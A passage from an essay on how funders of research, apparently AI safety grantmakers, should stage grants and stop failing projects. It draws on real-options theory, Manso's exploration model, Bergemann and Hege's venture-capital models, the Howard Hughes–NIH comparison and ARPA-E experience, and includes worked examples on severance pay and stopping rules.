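McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that stopping a project is only one kind of flexibility, since a firm can also shrink, delay or redirect it. They object to rigid criteria because people write them when they know least about the project. In one of their examples, a company planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. On McGrath's advice, the team began with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it was. Because the company had spent little, it could more easily close the separate venture later and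 move the work into an existing business. The example is plausible, but McGrath is describing the results of her own advice.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics treat a real trade-off as a mere problem of implementation. This is a fair criticism, because a team free to pursue any promising result is harder to stop than one with a single fixed goal. But grantmakers can avoid much of the trade-off by treating a new goal as a new proposal. A team that changes its goal then loses its claim to the original scale-up grant but may apply for another pilot.

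With the same costs and payoff as before, scaling a project directly for its new purpose is worthwhile only if it has at least a 25% chance of success. A new pilot, costing 1, is worthwhile if that chance is above about 3%, provided the funder will stop if the pilot fails. The funder can therefore follow up a surprising discovery without committing to scale it. To prevent a team from living indefinitely on new pilots, the funder should make it compete with other applicants for each one.

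### Why researchers may avoid risky work

The calculations so far assume that researchers would do the same work whether or not the funder might stop them. Suppose the threat leads a team to give up a 20% chance of a payoff of 40 for a safer plan with a 60% chance of 15. The team's average payoff rises from 8 to 9, and it succeeds three times as often. But for a funder who always stops failures, the value of staging falls from 5 to 2, because most of that value came from the rare large payoff. A more lenient funder would do better if the team kept the riskier plan and the funder still stopped more than 62.5% of failures.

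The economist Gustavo Manso explained in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) why strict funders might get more conventional work. In his model, a worker chooses in each of two periods between a standard method with known odds of success and a new one with unknown odds. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but trying it shows whether it is worth using again.

Suppose the standard method works half the time. The new method has a 35% chance of being sound, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. A worker who uses the standard method twice can expect 1.0 successes. A worker who tries the new method first, and returns to the standard one if it fails, can expect

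0.35 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

Without the threat of dismissal, trying the new method is slightly better than using the standard one. But if the funder dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the standard method gives 0.75 expected successes and the new one only 0.70. The threat reverses the ranking because a worker who tries the new method and fails can't go back to the standard one.

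Manso found that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for success later. A large reward for early success would push people towards the standard method. Early failure can result from laziness as well as exploration, which is another reason to reward later success. If the funder only wants people to use a known method well, ordinary performance pay and strict termination rules work better.

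Azoulay and colleagues point out that ARPA agencies expect managers to explore more than their teams do. A manager can back several risky approaches, accept that most will fail, and still hold each team to a definite target. This works when the manager has already chosen the idea to test, as when two teams build rival monitors, but less well for a grant to explore a new field, where the team needs to abandon its first ideas as it learns.

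Under Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, DARPA made more use of "go/no-go" milestones and ended projects that missed them. Azoulay and colleagues note that the share of its money going to academic researchers fell by half. The milestones may have discouraged academics, but DARPA was also moving towards applied military work, which could explain the fall by itself.

### Why researchers may delay bad news

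A team that expects to lose its funding also has a reason to hide disappointing results. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Ulrich Hege studied a version of this problem in models of venture capital published in 1998 and 2005. In these models, an investor funds a project in stages without knowing whether it can succeed. The recipient controls the money and can benefit from diverting it. If the project hasn't succeeded, the investor may be unable to tell whether the project is bad or nobody has done much work on it.

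Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or hopeless, and each stage of honest work on a sound project has a 40% chance of success. After one stage without success, the chance that the project is sound falls from 50% to 37.5%. But if the team spent the stage on something else, the true chance is still 50%, and the funder has paid for a test that never took place. The team can then ask for more time, and so can a team that did the work and knows the project is hopeless.

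In Bergemann and Hege's 2005 model, funding ends earlier than would be best, because the investor has to leave the recipient enough of the potential gain to make honest work worthwhile. They also found that both sides may be better off when the investor can't see how the recipient uses the money, because the investor is then in effect committed to a limited period of funding, and the recipient has less to gain from dragging the work out. A manager who visits often and can always grant another extension may therefore weaken a team's incentive to finish, even though the visits give the manager better information.

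AI safety researchers are often strongly committed to the cause, so many would report a dead end immediately. But commitment can also make them reluctant to give up on an idea they believe could prevent a disaster. A funder who relies on a team's own judgement of its prospects can therefore learn late that a project isn't working, even if everyone has been honest.

### What the Howard Hughes comparison shows

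The best-known evidence for tolerating failure comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds "people, not projects" and lets its investigators change direction. Until its 2018 competition, it appointed investigators for renewable terms of about five years and phased out funding for those it didn't renew. The terms are now seven years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects for shorter periods.

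*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. It gave more weight to the scientists who most resembled the investigators, and compared each group's work before and after the appointments. After their appointments, the investigators published about 40% more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

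The comparison is careful, but the institute chose its investigators and may have seen promise that their publication records didn't show. It also gave them more freedom, longer funding and more prestige at once, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from tolerating failure. These investigators were also some of the most successful biologists in America, with laboratories and university jobs. A funder can safely be patient with people who have such records, but giving an untested team the same freedom could produce much weaker work.

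The institute also declines to renew some investigators. Its example supports waiting several years before judging people, but not funding them regardless of results. Even the first review would come too late for a funder who expects powerful AI within three years.

### Making it easier to stop

Fixing the stopping rule in advance makes it harder for a team or manager to redefine success. But a mechanical rule would also stop some projects that would have recovered. If ARPA-E had ended every project after two red quarters in a row, and the usual odds of recovery applied, about a third of those projects would otherwise have had a better rating one quarter later. The National Academies give the example of a project whose lead scientist falls ill, which isn't evidence about whether the technology works. A reasonable compromise is to make stopping the default and allow one extension, with a written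 reason and a new date.

Another common suggestion is to have someone other than the original sponsor decide whether to end a project. McGrath and colleagues list this among the conditions that help organisations end projects, along with public spending limits and regular evaluation. It makes sense because a manager who chose a project has a reputation to protect. At ARPA-E, however, 70% of projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies found no link between a change of manager and early termination. With only 25 terminations, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The new managers also took over these projects as part of their normal work, not as independent reviewers.

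Guler warns that safeguards against one person's bias can introduce office politics, for example when committee members protect each other's projects. A single outsider may be better than a committee. Sometimes the outsider only needs to ask a question, as when a colleague's question led ARIA's manager to cancel the £18 million award.

Closing a project is unpopular, so managers also need a reason to do it. Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that closing a project is a personal risk for a manager, because the project's leader may be a peer or future employer. That risk is probably greater in AI safety, because the field is smaller and grantmakers often know the people they fund. Gerbi says that letting managers move the money to more promising projects encourages them to take the risk. If the funder takes back the unspent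 money instead, managers have a reason to let weak projects continue.

Severance pay also gives the team a reason to report failure early. Suppose a $200,000 pilot lasts a year and the team discovers after three months that its technique can't work. If it says nothing, it spends another $150,000. If the funder offers three months' money for stopping early, the team receives $50,000 and the funder saves $100,000. But a team that cares only about income would still keep quiet, because nine months' money is better than three. Offering the full nine months would save no cash, but the researchers could start on something better straight away, which could be worth the money in a field where good researchers are scarcer than funding.

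Some experimental evidence supports severance. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a simulated business in a laboratory. The threat of dismissal discouraged them from trying new strategies, and severance pay reduced this effect. A short game with small payments is weak evidence about research careers, but the result agrees with Manso's model.

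The funder should make severance, and any other reward for stopping, depend on a useful report of what went wrong. A well-documented failure can be valuable: if it prevents two other teams from spending $200,000 each on the same idea, it has saved twice the cost of the pilot. Gerbi goes further and argues that a project fails only if nobody shares what it learned, which is too generous to a project that taught nobody anything. The report should include the code, data and failed attempts, so that another team can check whether the idea was bad or the work was poor. Funders can also count such reports in a researcher's favour when judging later applications, which may matter more to a young researcher than a few months' pay.

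A funder can be tolerant during the pilot and strict when it ends. During the pilot, the team can change methods and fail repeatedly without losing its money, so it has the chance to explore that Manso's model requires. The funder then makes a scale-up grant only if the results meet a standard set at the start, and otherwise pays for an orderly finish. In the example, such a funder spends the full 1 on every pilot, including the hopeless ones, but avoids the much larger cost of scaling those up.
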